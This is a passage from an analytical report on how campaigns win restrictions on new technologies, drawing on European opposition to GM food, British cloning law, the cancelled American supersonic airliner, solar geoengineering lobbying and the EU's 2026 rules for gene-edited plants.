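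The best evidence on how campaigns win support before any harm has happened comes from Britain in 1999. In the two years after GM soya arrived, Friends of the Earth, the Consumers' Association, the organic farmers of the Soil Association and several public figures formed a loose coalition. In August 1998, the food scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had damaged the immune systems of rats. He had not published the work, and his institute suspended him. An environmental organisation then arranged for about 20 scientists to sign a letter supporting him. The Guardian printed it on 12 February 1999, and GM food stayed on the front pages for more than a week.

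Unlike the earlier triggers, Pusztai's claim was that a GM food was harmful. But the Royal Society, Britain's national science academy, reviewed the research that June and found that "no conclusions should be drawn from it", as spiked's *GM food* (2002) reports. Durant and Lindsey think the letter merely set off a debate that was ready to start, and that some other event might have done the same. If they are right, the two years of organising mattered more than Pusztai's potato research.

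Harrison reached a similar view in a longer study of the GM protests, concluding that trigger events were vital, but in combination with activism. The study drew on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians, who could correct an outsider's mistakes but couldn't measure how much the organising added. Harrison also cites a survey of 120 experts on protest, but is inconsistent about which organisational factor they considered most important. In one place it is the ability to grow quickly after a trigger event, and in another it is disruptive tactics.

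Groups that organised for a triggering event that never came are easy to overlook, so successful campaigns may make preparation seem more reliable than it is. Preparation is also sometimes unnecessary. Opponents of human cloning had no single movement ready when Dolly the sheep was announced, but hardly anyone defended reproductive cloning, and international bodies declared against it within months. Preparation probably matters most when a company or government intends to resist the campaign.

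### Tone and amount of press coverage

British newspapers covered biotechnology fairly often and mostly favourably between 1973 and 1996, and the public generally supported it. This suggests that frequent coverage does not by itself turn people against a technology. Harrison, looking across Europe, also concludes that tone mattered more than quantity, because newspapers that dramatised the risks and played down the benefits made their readers more opposed.

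Durant and Lindsey compared newspapers that campaigned against GM food, such as the Daily Mail and the Independent on Sunday, with others that only reported on it, such as The Times. Before February 1999, about a third of the campaigning papers' GM articles were commentary, while the other papers had published no commentary. The campaigning papers also raised most of the new issues, which the others then took up. On the day the Mirror called Tony Blair "The Prime Monster" for eating GM food, The Daily Telegraph reported that he had endorsed it. Specialist science journalists never wrote more than 15% of the news articles in any phase of the debate.

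The study analysed articles and did not track readers' opinions, so it cannot show that the campaigning newspapers changed anyone's mind. It suggests that influence ran both ways. The Daily Mail and the Daily Express were competing for circulation and chose a cause they expected readers to like. The Sunday Times had earlier campaigned without success against the accepted science on AIDS. An editor can probably speed up a change in opinion that has already started, but campaigners would be unwise to rely on an editor to start one.

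People also treated companies' actions as evidence of danger. When supermarkets removed GM ingredients, mainly to protect their competitive position, members of British focus groups took this as confirmation that they had been eating unsafe food for years.

### The dispute over emotional messages

Harrison advises campaigners, including those who oppose advanced AI, to talk less about future risks and more about injustice. The argument comes partly from the sociologist William Gamson, who held that abstract reasoning about distant effects does not move people to act even when it convinces them. To get angry, people also need somebody to blame, and GM activists had Monsanto, which they called "Monsatan".

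However, people may support a technology even if they dread it or consider it unnatural. In 1999, half of the people who supported GM food without seeing a risk in it still agreed that it threatened the natural order, and 31% of them said they dreaded the idea of it. Europeans also accepted GM medicines that they considered risky, because they thought the medicines were useful. Gaskell calls usefulness a precondition for support. The first GM foods were easy to campaign against because they offered shoppers so little.

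A more serious objection is that emotional campaigns can win by misleading people. Many supporters of the American state bans on solar geoengineering believed that secret spraying had already begun. European opposition to GM food is a less extreme case. In the 2010 survey, beliefs about safety predicted people's views on GM food far better than beliefs about its benefits, fairness or naturalness did. Scientists generally consider the approved foods safe, so much of the opposition was probably based on a mistaken belief that they were dangerous.

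Van Dyck and colleagues see opposition as a refusal of patents and corporate control, and they object to explanations that blame irrational fear or ignorance. Their account fits many activists but is less convincing for the wider public, although the survey's questions about GM food were not designed to test it.

A campaign against a present injustice is easier to defend than one that draws on people's fear of something else, because its complaint can be true. Europeans were, for example, eating genetically modified soya that wasn't labelled. But a government can correct the injustice and let the technology continue, which is roughly what the EU did when it introduced labelling rules and resumed approvals.

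### Whether the support lasted

If a scare about beef helped turn Europeans against GM food, opposition might have faded along with the scare. In Britain it did for a while, falling from 53% of people with an opinion in 1999 to 37% in 2002, close to its 1996 level. *Climate change for biotechnology* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2003) describes the same recovery in support. Opposition returned by 2005, but in 2010, 44% of Britons with an opinion wanted to encourage GM food, the highest figure among the 32 countries surveyed. Mad cow disease began in Britain, and newspapers there had campaigned fiercely against GM food, so the British case gives some support to the objection that fear carried over from another scare does not last.

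Support for GM food in France fell from 43% in 1996 to 28% in 1999 and 16% in 2010, and in Greece from 49% to 21% and then 10%. Opposition persisted after the distrust that helped to create it had eased. Nanowerk's *Europeans and biotechnologies in 2010* (2010) reported that the crisis of confidence caused by BSE and other failures of regulation no longer dominated public attitudes, but that entrenched views about GM food remained. Optimism about biotechnology in general had returned to its 1991 level by 2005.

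The moratorium may have helped sustain that opposition. Gaskell, Allansdottir and their co-authors wonder whether it reinforced people's worries, since a halt implies that something is wrong. Dutch opposition, which had hardly changed during the scares, doubled between 1999 and 2005. A campaign may therefore need to draw on fear from other scares only until it wins a restriction, which people can then take as a sign that the fear was justified. This is a plausible reading of the polls, but nobody has tested it directly.

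GM food has since become a less pressing worry. *Food safety in the EU* (2025), a survey for the European Food Safety Authority, first asked people which of 15 food topics they had heard of, then which of those concerned them most. GM ingredients came ninth, at 25%. Asked to describe their food worries in their own words, only 6% mentioned GM organisms or biotechnology. The campaign group GMWatch reports concern at 66% in 2010 and 27% in 2019, but much of that fall may come from a change in the question, because people choosing their main worries from a list leave out the lesser ones.

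The fear has spread only partly to newer techniques. In 2010, 55% of Europeans supported putting a gene from wild crab apples into apple trees to resist disease, but only 33% supported using a gene from a bacterium or an animal. Interviewers told respondents that both methods would reduce pesticide use, so the difference probably reflects how natural each one seemed.

In the 2025 survey, 9% chose new biotechnology such as genome editing as a main concern. Only 37% had heard of it, compared with 59% for GM ingredients. Among people who had heard of each, about a quarter were worried about genome editing and roughly four in ten about GM ingredients. In 2019, 22% had heard of genome editing and 4% were worried about it, so worry seems to have grown slightly faster than awareness, though the 2025 question covered new biotechnology more broadly.

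## Whether restriction depends on nobody yet profiting

A minister deciding whether to restrict a technology hears from worried voters, but also from anyone who would lose by the restriction. Campaigners who start early hope to win while hardly anyone is in that position. Their reasoning has four steps:

- People fight harder to keep a gain than to win a new one.
- A small group with much at stake organises better than a large group whose members each have little at stake.
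- Before deployment, no small group has a gain to keep.
- A restriction therefore meets the least resistance before deployment.

### Why existing gains are hard to take away

Experiments support the idea that people are reluctant to give up what they have. In a 1990 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who had just received a mug wanted about twice as much money for it as other students would pay. The economist John List later found that experienced dealers in sports memorabilia were much more willing to trade. The managers of a seed company are probably more like the dealers than the students.

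Companies have a more practical reason to defend an existing business. *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying* (Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud, 2007) uses a mathematical model to explain why governments so often support ailing industries. If firms in a growing industry win a favour from the government, newcomers enter and compete away the extra profit. Newcomers stay out of a declining industry unless profits there are high, because they would have to pay for equipment they could not resell. The established firms therefore keep what they win by lobbying, so they lobby harder.

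The model compares growing industries with declining ones, so it applies to undeployed technologies only by analogy. But a pioneer who pays to get a new technology legalised may likewise end up benefiting rivals who arrive later. An established company can also pay its lobbyists out of sales, while a new one has to spend its investors' money.

### Olson's theory of small groups

The claim about small groups comes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people in a large group usually won't act on a common interest, even if they all agree on the goal, because each member enjoys the result whether or not they helped, and one person's help makes almost no difference. Many scholars had assumed that people with a common interest would act on it.

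Suppose a ban on a new seed would cost four companies $100 million each and be worth $10 to each of 60 million shoppers. A company gains by spending $2 million on lobbying if that cuts the chance of a ban by more than two percentage points. A shopper has little financial reason to march for the ban, because a day of their time is worth more than $10 and one extra marcher barely changes the odds. The companies may well win, even though the ban would be worth $600 million to shoppers and cost the companies $400 million.

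Large groups can overcome this problem with what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. A trade union can make membership a condition of employment, and a medical association can offer its members insurance. In a later encyclopedia article, *collective action* (2008), Olson adds that people hoping to enter an industry have such incentives less often than established groups do, and that organising usually takes a long time. Both points favour campaigners who act early.

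American tariffs are a standard example. Knowledge Problem's *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs* quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who thought the interests for and against tariffs were about equal in theory. But nearly all the pressure on Congress came from supporters.

The theory is less reliable about protest movements. Oliver (2014), in *paradox of group size*, points out that black Americans and women have built much larger movements than Armenian Americans or paraplegics, because larger groups have more money and more people who might take part. Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013) describes Gunnar Trumbull's argument that weak, diffuse groups can even have a political advantage. One reason may be that voters trust consumer groups more readily than companies. Olson himself wrote that the theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic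 and religious organisations. Few people who joined Greenpeace or the Pro-Life Alliance expected to gain personally, so his theory is better at predicting how companies will behave than whether campaigners will turn up.

The claim that nobody has anything to lose before deployment is the weakest of the four steps. Scientists may have built careers on the research, a government may already be paying contractors, and the company that hopes to sell the product may be old and rich. For example, Monsanto sold weedkiller long before it sold GM seed.

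The claim is more accurate when a technology's benefits would be spread thinly across the public. AI Impacts gives the example of trials that deliberately infect volunteers. These might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but it is unclear whether the vaccine makers would have earned more. Regulators get blamed for approving something that goes badly and receive little credit for approving something good, so they have little reason to say yes unless someone with a product to sell is pressing them.

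### What the cases show

| Case | Who already gained | What opponents won | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Nobody | National bans | Yes, so far |
| Research cloning | Some scientists, through grants and careers | Bans in some countries | Partly |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists, but no industry | A voluntary halt | Seven months |
| Particle releases in the stratosphere | Hardly anybody | Cancelled experiments | Informally, so far |
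| GM crops grown in Europe | Seed companies, and farmers mostly overseas | A halt to approvals, then national bans | Yes |
| GM animal feed imported by Europe | European livestock farmers and overseas growers | A halt to new approvals | No |
| American supersonic airliner, 1971 | Contractors developing it | An end to public funding | Yes |

The record only partly fits the idea that restriction depends on nobody yet profiting. If it did, the first four restrictions should have lasted and the last three should have failed. But two of the three cases with an existing industry ended in a lasting restriction, and the recombinant DNA halt collapsed before anyone had sold a product.

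Cloning fits the argument best. Reproductive cloning had almost no beneficiaries, and even governments that otherwise disagreed wanted to prohibit it. The UN treaty failed because governments could not agree about research cloning, which had the support of scientists and of patients who hoped for new treatments. These supporters fought for treatments that did not yet exist, which is a problem for the view that prospective beneficiaries put up little resistance. But their strength only partly explains the deadlock, because religious campaigners also refused to compromise.

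### How a growing seed business lost in Europe

Genetically modified seed was already a fast-growing business when Europe stopped approving new crops. Worldwide sales rose from roughly $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. Three companies held about half the market, and investors valued Monsanto alone at more than $25 billion.

Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998, and biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. They may have found American policymakers easier to influence than European ones. A comparison of lobbying on many issues found that in the United States corporations succeeded 89% of the time and citizens' groups 40%, while in Europe corporations and citizens' groups each succeeded about 60% of the time.

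The biggest losers were mostly outside Europe, but that cannot fully explain the defeat, because European companies were also developing GM crops, including Rhône-Poulenc in France and AgrEvo in Germany. France was still one of the five governments that promised to suspend approvals.

A bigger weakness was that the companies had few European customers who would fight for them. Most European farmers had little use for insect-resistant maize and grew little of the soya that was so profitable in America, and shoppers gained almost nothing from GM crops. Some farmers joined the campaign against them.

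Supermarkets had far more influence over European shoppers than seed companies did, and they sided with the campaign once they seemed likely to lose customers by keeping GM ingredients. An existing industry can therefore strengthen a restriction if it expects to gain, or at least to avoid a loss. American support for controls on ozone-depleting chemicals likewise grew after companies such as DuPont saw that they could sell the substitutes.

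Imported feed had the local support that GM seed lacked, because European livestock farmers already depended on it, and the imports continued.

### The American supersonic airliner

The United States began a programme to build a supersonic airliner in 1963. Boeing designed the aircraft and General Electric the engines, and the federal government paid most of the development cost. The contractors were therefore earning money from an aircraft that had never flown, and thousands of their employees depended on it for their jobs.

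Opponents had an advantage because people could hear the harm. In 1964 the government flew supersonic military aircraft over Oklahoma City for six months, producing more than 1,200 sonic booms, and many residents complained. In 1967 William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Other critics objected to the cost, the noise around airports and possible damage to the ozone layer.

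Congress stopped the funding in March 1971, with the Senate voting 51 to 46. The House of Representatives tried to revive the project in May, but the Senate refused. No American company has since put a supersonic airliner into service.

The contractors nearly won, since three senators changing sides would have reversed the March vote. They lost partly because the project needed more public money, so opponents could stop it by persuading Congress not to pay, without having to pass a ban. A company developing the same aircraft with its own money would have been harder to stop.

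The aircraft may also have been a poor investment. Concorde, its British and French rival, carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only British Airways and Air France bought it. The cancellation therefore lasted without much commercial pressure to reverse it.

### Why nobody has tried to clone a baby

Sandberg attributes the success of the reproductive cloning bans to weak demand, which would also explain why no industry formed to oppose them. If weak demand caused both, early action deserves less of the credit for the bans' success.

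In 2020 Greely asked why nobody had announced an effort to make a cloned baby. Scientists had known for nearly seven years that they could clone human embryos, and many countries had never banned reproductive cloning. Greely wanted to think people had realized that a clone would never be an exact copy of anybody, and so would not be very special, but he doubted it and called the question "a real mystery".

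Demand for human cloning would be low even without a law, because most infertile couples can try IVF or use donated eggs or sperm, and the monkey experiments suggest that a cloned pregnancy would probably fail. The laws may still have had an effect, since a clinic that could advertise openly might have found customers and invested in making the method safer.

Demand for research cloning has changed too. Greely notes that cloned embryos now compete with induced pluripotent stem cells, which scientists make by reprogramming ordinary body cells, without using eggs or embryos. Researchers therefore have less to gain from cloning, and less reason to fight the remaining bans, than they did in 2005.

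Sorting the cases by demand explains the outcomes better than sorting them by whether anyone already profited.

| | Weak demand | Strong demand |
|---|---|---|
| No industry yet | Reproductive cloning: bans lasted | Recombinant DNA: halt ended. Research cloning: some bans loosened |
| Existing industry | GM seed in Europe and the supersonic airliner: restrictions lasted | GM feed in Europe: imports continued |

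Restrictions lasted where few people wanted the product and failed or weakened where many did. But demand is easier to judge in hindsight. Airlines had reserved about 120 of Boeing's supersonic aircraft before the cancellation, so an observer in 1970 might reasonably have counted the airliner among the products that many people wanted. Six cases also cannot prove a general rule, especially when people remember all six because somebody restricted something.

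### Stardust and other prospective beneficiaries

People who expect to profit can start lobbying before they have sold anything. The clearest example in solar geoengineering is Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company founded by three physicists in 2023. Young reports that it had raised $75 million by September 2026, including $60 million from an October 2025 funding round led by the climate investment firm Lowercarbon Capital. The other investors included Exor, the Agnelli family's holding company. SRM360 calls Stardust the largest recipient of money in a field otherwise dominated by non-profits and public research.

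Hiar (2025), in *Betting on climate failure, these investors could earn billions*, counted more than $115.8 million that over 50 funders had put into nine start-ups whose technology could limit sunlight. Stardust had received nearly 65% of it. Reflect Orbital, which is developing satellite mirrors and seems to be one of the nine, raised another $73.5 million in November 2026, according to Climate Solutions News' *Reflect Orbital Raises $73.5m for Satellite Mirrors to Light Solar Farms* (2026). That would bring the total to about $189 million, but the new investment is mainly in lighting solar farms after dark. The company told Hiar that it could also turn its mirrors to reflect sunlight away from the Earth.

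Finn Murphy, whose firm put more than $1 million into Stardust, told Hiar that the company could be worth tens of billions of dollars. He also said it would be better "if we lost all our money and this wasn't necessary". The investment can make sense even if success is unlikely. If Stardust would be worth $10 billion if its system were used, a 1% chance of that is worth $100 million, more than the company has raised. A ban that removed that chance would cost investors $100 million in expected value, even though they had not yet made any money from the company.

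Olson's theory suggests that such investors could organise well, because there are few of them and one company would collect much of the benefit from any favourable law. Patents would also reduce the risk, central to Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's model, that rivals would share the gains. Hiar (2026), in *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*, reported that Stardust is seeking patents on its particles. In a 2023 presentation to investors, the company forecast revenue of about $1.5 billion a year after full deployment, which could come as soon as 2035. The company says the presentation is out of date.

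Stardust hired the law firm Holland & Knight to lobby Congress in early 2025. According to *Geoengineering startup has been secretly lobbying Congress for months* (Hiar and Mathiesen, 2025), the firm did not disclose the work at the time and blamed the omission on a clerical error. Stardust wants government contracts and rules for the technology. Janos Pasztor, a former UN official whom Stardust paid for advice, recommended that it support a de facto moratorium on deployment and consider opening its patents to the public. The company says governments should decide whether to deploy its system.

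Whether prospective beneficiaries can lobby as hard as incumbents depends largely on how much money they can raise. Stardust has raised about half as much in total as biotechnology companies spent on American lobbying in six years. But investors can put in far more when they expect an enormous market. OpenAI raised $62.5 billion in 2025, though it already had paying customers.

Lobbying by a company with no product in service may also have helped loosen an old restriction. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to repeal the ban. The start-up Boom Supersonic had lobbied for the change.

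Stardust still has no customers. Murphy acknowledged that "there is not currently demand for this solution", and Lowercarbon expects a return only if a customer can support many years of safe deployment. In *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology*, the climate economist Gernot Wagner told Hiar and Mathiesen that it was unreasonable to expect a government to buy Stardust's technology for a billion dollars.

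Demand may be growing, however. Hiar (2026) reports in *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* that two former government insiders said in September 2026 that American and European policymakers were privately considering the technology. Lazard sees states and companies increasingly pursuing geoengineering for strategic advantage. Some governments might therefore buy a system for fear that a rival would control it, even if they were unsure of its value for the climate.

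The fossil fuel industry could become a more powerful ally of solar geoengineering than any start-up, because it already has money and lobbyists. *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies* (Hiar, 2026) reports that a former Trump adviser suggested research on the technology might give fossil fuels a temporary lifeline. AI Impacts remarks that an oil executive who paid for reflective particles to protect the business "sounds like a Bond movie villain", and concern about reputation may have discouraged oil companies from getting involved so far.

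### Helpful, but neither necessary nor sufficient

Campaigners won lasting restrictions against companies that already profited from GM seed and the supersonic airliner, so a restriction can last even where an industry exists. Nor does the absence of an industry guarantee that a restriction will last. Recombinant DNA had no industry in 1974, but the scientists who wanted to resume the experiments also helped decide when the halt should end.

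Restricting a technology seems to be easier when nobody yet profits from it. The best evidence is that Europe restricted the planting of GM crops much more tightly than imports of GM feed, though differences in the EU's rules explain part of that gap.

The seed companies' defeat suggests that campaigners should ask who would lose from a restriction and how much influence they have over the decision. A few scientists with no sales may have more influence than a company with billions in sales if they sit on the committee that writes the rules and the company has few local allies. Acting before deployment helps mainly when customers, workers and officials do not yet depend on the technology.

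For solar geoengineering, that time has not yet passed. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have banned it since Stardust was founded, and nothing suggests the company's lobbying has changed any law. A government contract would give Stardust revenue and give some officials a programme to defend. After years of large-scale cooling, termination shock would also make a sudden ban dangerous, so even people who had opposed deployment would have something to lose by stopping it.

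## Laws that prohibit a technique

Even when hardly anyone would lose from a restriction, legislators have to define what they are restricting. They often use a technique-based definition, which covers a thing because of how it is made. Such a law can fail to prevent the feared result if people can reach it by another method, or it can prohibit harmless uses of the method it names.

| | Made with the named technique | Made another way |
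|---|---|---|
| Feared result | The law applies, as intended | Gap: the law misses it |
| Harmless result | Overreach: the law applies anyway | The law leaves it alone, as intended |

Gaps in a law that prohibits a technique tend to widen as science advances. Suppose laboratories could run ten dangerous projects a year, nine of them with the prohibited technique. The law covers 90% of these projects. If a new technique makes another 20 dangerous projects possible each year, the same law covers nine out of 30, or 30%.

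Legislators have good reasons to name a technique in a ban, especially before a technology is in use. An inspector can see what a scientist is doing before there is any result to examine, and nobody may know yet which results would be harmful. Some campaigners also object to the technique itself. Someone who thinks it is wrong to make a human embryo without fertilisation won't see a ban on it as overreach, even if the result is harmless.

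### Britain's embryo act and Dolly's egg

Britain tried to outlaw human cloning six years before Dolly the sheep was born. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* set up a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, to license work with embryos outside the body. The Act also listed procedures that no licence could permit, including "replacing a nucleus of a cell of an embryo" with a nucleus from a person or another embryo (quoted in BioNews' *Never mind the law on cloning*).

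The clause described a method that starts with an embryo. The scientists who made Dolly started with an unfertilised egg, so the clause did not apply to their method.

Another problem was that the act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and Dolly's method involves no fertilisation. If a cloned embryo was not an embryo in law, nobody needed a licence to make one. In 1997 a lawyer advised the government that judges would consider the act's purpose and rule that it covered cloned embryos. Ministers relied on that advice for four years.

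In 2001 Bruno Quintavalle of the Pro-Life Alliance went to court to argue that the act did not cover cloned embryos. This was a risky argument for an opponent of cloning, because winning would leave cloning unregulated. But the government would then need a new law, and the Alliance could campaign for one that banned all human cloning.

The High Court ruled in Quintavalle's favour on 15 November 2001, in *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*. The health minister Lord Hunt said that anyone could now make a cloned embryo, for research or reproduction, without regulation under the 1990 act (Hansard, *HL Deb 26 November 2001 vol 629 cc10-60*).

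### The emergency act of 2001

The government appealed, but introduced a new bill without waiting for the result. An American company had just announced that it had cloned human embryos, and the Italian doctor Severino Antinori was still promising a cloned baby. The UK Parliament's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* became law on 4 December, 19 days after the ruling. The Act made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation".

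The act's main clause names fertilisation as the one acceptable technique and bars every other, so a scientist who invented a way to clone a person without fertilisation could not use it for a birth in Britain. The clause does not mention cloning or nuclear transfer. Hunt explained that such terms meant different things to different people in a fast-moving science. The 2001 act did not cover splitting an embryo to make twins, because the embryo is created by fertilisation. The 1990 act did cover splitting, and the regulator had said it would not license it for treatment.

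Baroness Knight, who opposed all human cloning, pointed out other gaps in the bill. It banned placing a cloned embryo in a woman, but not in an animal or an artificial womb, and it did not stop British scientists from exporting cloned embryos. She also doubted that it covered an embryo made from a human cell and an animal's egg, since no court had decided whether such an embryo was human. The Science and Technology Committee's *Fifth Report* notes that the 1990 act forbade licences for putting an embryo in an animal. After the High Court's ruling, however, that protection no longer extended to cloned embryos.

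Knight wanted to ban the creation of cloned embryos altogether, which would have closed most of these gaps. Ministers refused because they wanted research cloning to continue. Some of the gaps therefore resulted from this policy, and better drafting alone would not have removed them.

The lawsuit probably hastened the ban on cloned births more than it caused it. The Department of Health's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 Explanatory Notes* describe the act as fulfilling an existing government commitment.

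### How the judges closed the gap

On 18 January 2002, the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the High Court's ruling, as a minister reported in Hansard (*HC Deb 25 February 2002 vol 380 c969W*). Research cloning had been outside the 1990 act for about nine weeks. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed with the Court of Appeal in March 2003.

The House of Lords held in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* that the 1990 act's words about fertilisation set the point at which an embryo became protected, regardless of how it was made. Lord Bingham warned that judges who focus too much on details of wording can frustrate Parliament's purpose. Emily Jackson, a legal scholar and member of the regulator, explains in BioNews' *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* that, in the judges' view, Parliament could not have meant to separate fertilised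 embryos from other kinds, because in 1990 it did not occur to anyone that there could be other kinds.

Quintavalle disputed this in BioNews' *Shoddy judgement from Law Lords*. A 1984 official report had discussed making embryos without fertilisation, he wrote, and Parliament would hardly have banned replacing an embryo's nucleus if it had never heard of cloning. He was probably right that some legislators knew about cloning, but that does not show they wanted to leave cloned embryos unregulated, as his reading of the act would have done.

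His supporters had a better complaint, which was that the judges were inconsistent. They read the definition of an embryo according to its purpose but let a literal reading of the clause on replacing a nucleus stand. Reading both literally would have left research cloning unregulated, while reading both by purpose might have banned it. The combination allowed it under licence, as the government had wanted. BioNews defended this result, arguing that Parliament had opposed cloned babies but supported embryo research.

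### From a banned technique to a permitted embryo

The 1990 act also overreached. Scientists in Newcastle wanted to study ways of preventing mitochondrial disease, which mothers can pass on through the small amount of DNA outside the nucleus. They planned to move the nuclear DNA of one fertilised egg into another with healthy mitochondria. This method was close to the one the act had banned to prevent cloning, although it would not copy an existing person.

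The regulator at first refused permission under a different clause, which forbade "altering the genetic structure of any cell" in an embryo. According to BioNews, its appeals committee then heard that "genetic structure" had no precise scientific meaning and allowed the research.

The UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* deleted the clause about replacing a nucleus. Doctors may now place only a "permitted embryo" in a woman. An embryo is permitted only if it comes from the fertilisation of a permitted egg by permitted sperm and no one has altered its DNA or added cells to it. These provisions replaced the 2001 act, which stopped applying in October 2009.

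| British law | What it names | Effect on Dolly's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 act, banned techniques | Replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell | None, because the method uses an egg |
| 1990 act, definition of an embryo | An embryo "where fertilisation is complete" | None according to the High Court; licence required according to the higher courts |
| 2001 act | Placing in a woman an embryo made other than by fertilisation | No births; research unaffected |
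| 2008 act | Placing in a woman anything but a permitted embryo | No births; research still possible under licence |

A list of what is allowed leaves fewer gaps than a list of what is banned, because any new technique is illegal until somebody adds it to the list. It also bans more harmless cases, so legislators have to make exceptions. The 2008 act let ministers make an exception for mitochondrial disease by regulation, and Parliament approved the regulations in 2015. The act still excludes eggs that scientists may one day grow from a patient's skin cells, even if these prove safe.

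Legislators can also define an embryo without depending on fertilisation. In Australia, the New South Wales *Human Cloning for Reproduction and Other Prohibited Practices Act 2003* defines a human embryo to include the product of "any other process" that starts its organised development.

### What the EU counts as genetically modified

EU Directive 2001/18, which resulted from the 1990s campaign against GM crops, still defines a genetically modified organism as any organism other than a human being whose genetic material has been changed "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". The definition depends on whether the change came about naturally, regardless of whether the result is harmless or useful.

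An annex exempts mutagenesis, the practice of causing mutations in an organism's own DNA. Plant breeders had done this for decades by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, which causes many mutations in random places, then growing the seeds and keeping the few useful plants. Legislators regarded the resulting crops as genetically modified but exempted them because the older methods had a long safety record.

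Gene editing became widespread only after the directive. A breeder uses an enzyme to cut a plant's DNA at a chosen place. As the cell repairs the cut, it may lose or gain a few letters of the genetic code. This is also mutagenesis, so companies could argue that the exemption covered it.

The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and several other groups went to court to have newer forms of mutagenesis regulated, especially when breeders used them to make crops tolerate weedkillers. On 25 July 2018, in case C-528/16, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the directive's exemption for mutagenesis did not cover methods that had appeared or mostly developed since the directive was adopted. Like the House of Lords, the court relied on the purpose of an old law to extend regulation to a technique that legislators had not had in mind.

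After the ruling, a breeder who changed a single DNA letter by gene editing needed a full GMO authorisation, while one who changed thousands at random with a chemical needed none. If the danger comes from unintended changes to a plant's DNA, the directive is too strict on the first breeder and too lenient on the second. Defenders of the ruling can answer that people have eaten the products of random mutagenesis for decades. This history was a reasonable ground for caution about a new technique, but each new random mutant is also a plant nobody has eaten before.

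### Why a laboratory cannot identify the method

Laboratories detect conventional GM crops by looking for DNA that does not belong in the plant. In MON810 maize, for example, they can test for the point where a bacterial gene joins the maize DNA, because no natural mutation would produce the same join.

A small gene edit may leave no trace of the technique used to make it. If a breeder changes one letter in a wheat gene from A to G, radiation or an ordinary copying error in a field could have caused the same change. A laboratory that knows where to look can find the G, but the letter is chemically the same however the change was made. A network of European GMO laboratories concluded in 2023 that no analytical method can distinguish products with identical DNA by their origin, according to the European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products*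 (2026).

A test of a grain might not show whether it was edited, so inspectors have to rely on breeders' records, which makes compliance hard to check. Imports are even harder to check, since an exporting country that doesn't regulate edited plants may not require anyone to keep such records. A dishonest importer could call an edited grain conventional, and inspectors might not be able to disprove it.

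### The EU's two new categories

The EU adopted new rules for some gene-edited plants on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, the rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 but apply only from 17 July 2028, and these plants remain under the old GMO rules until then.

The new regulation still classifies plants first by the technique used to make them. It covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis, which changes DNA at chosen places, or cisgenesis, which inserts DNA that conventional breeders could have obtained by crossing related plants. Plants with genes from species that cannot cross with them, such as bacteria, stay under the 2001 directive.

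The regulation then divides the plants it covers by what is in their DNA. Category 1 plants count as equivalent to conventional ones and are exempt from the GMO rules. Everything else falls into category 2 and still needs authorisation. To qualify for category 1, a plant has to meet these criteria:

- In targeted mutagenesis, each insertion or substitution is at most 20 letters long, but a deletion can be any length.
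- Targeted mutagenesis makes no more than three changes to any one protein-coding sequence, not counting introns, the stretches that cells cut out before making the protein.
- DNA inserted by cisgenesis comes in a continuous piece from the breeders' gene pool. It must not interrupt one of the plant's own genes, unless the resulting combination already exists in that pool.
- The plant has no more than 20 changes in total for each set of chromosomes.
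- The breeder did not intend to make the plant tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide.

The fourth criterion allows more changes in plants with more copies of their genome. A tomato, with two sets of chromosomes, can have up to 40 changes, while bread wheat, with six sets, can have up to 120.

In a hypothetical case, a breeder deletes 200 letters from a tomato gene that mildew exploits, inserts 12 letters into a stretch of DNA that regulates ripening, and adds a complete disease-resistance gene from a wild tomato that can cross with the cultivated kind. The breeder makes each change in both sets of chromosomes, for a total of six. The long deletion is acceptable, the 12-letter insertion is under the limit, and the wild gene comes from the gene pool. If the wild gene also sits between the tomato's own genes without interrupting one, the plant belongs in category 1, though small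 alterations to the plan would disqualify it.

| What the breeder does instead | Status of the tomato |
|---|---|
| Inserts 25 letters that no related plant has, instead of 12 | Category 2 |
| Makes four separate edits to one protein-coding sequence | Category 2 |
| Changes a single letter so that the plant survives a weedkiller | Category 2 |
| Adds a gene from a bacterium and leaves it there | Ordinary GMO under the 2001 directive |
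| Uses a bacterial gene during editing, then removes every trace | Still category 1 |

Potatoes are harder to classify, because most have four sets of chromosomes and a breeder may need to disable all four copies of a gene. The annex does not make clear whether this would count as one change in each of four sequences, which is allowed, or four changes in one sequence, which is not. The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* includes a plan to adopt detailed rules in early 2028 on how breeders must show that they meet the criteria.

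The procedure will also be much quicker. For a plant going straight to market, the European Food Safety Authority will have 30 working days to check whether it meets the criteria, and the Commission will have another 30 to prepare a decision. Neither will assess whether the plant is safe. National governments will only be able to advise on the Commission's decision, so a minority of them will no longer be able to stop such a plant by withholding votes, as five governments did with GM crops in 1999.

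### Arguments for and against the regulation

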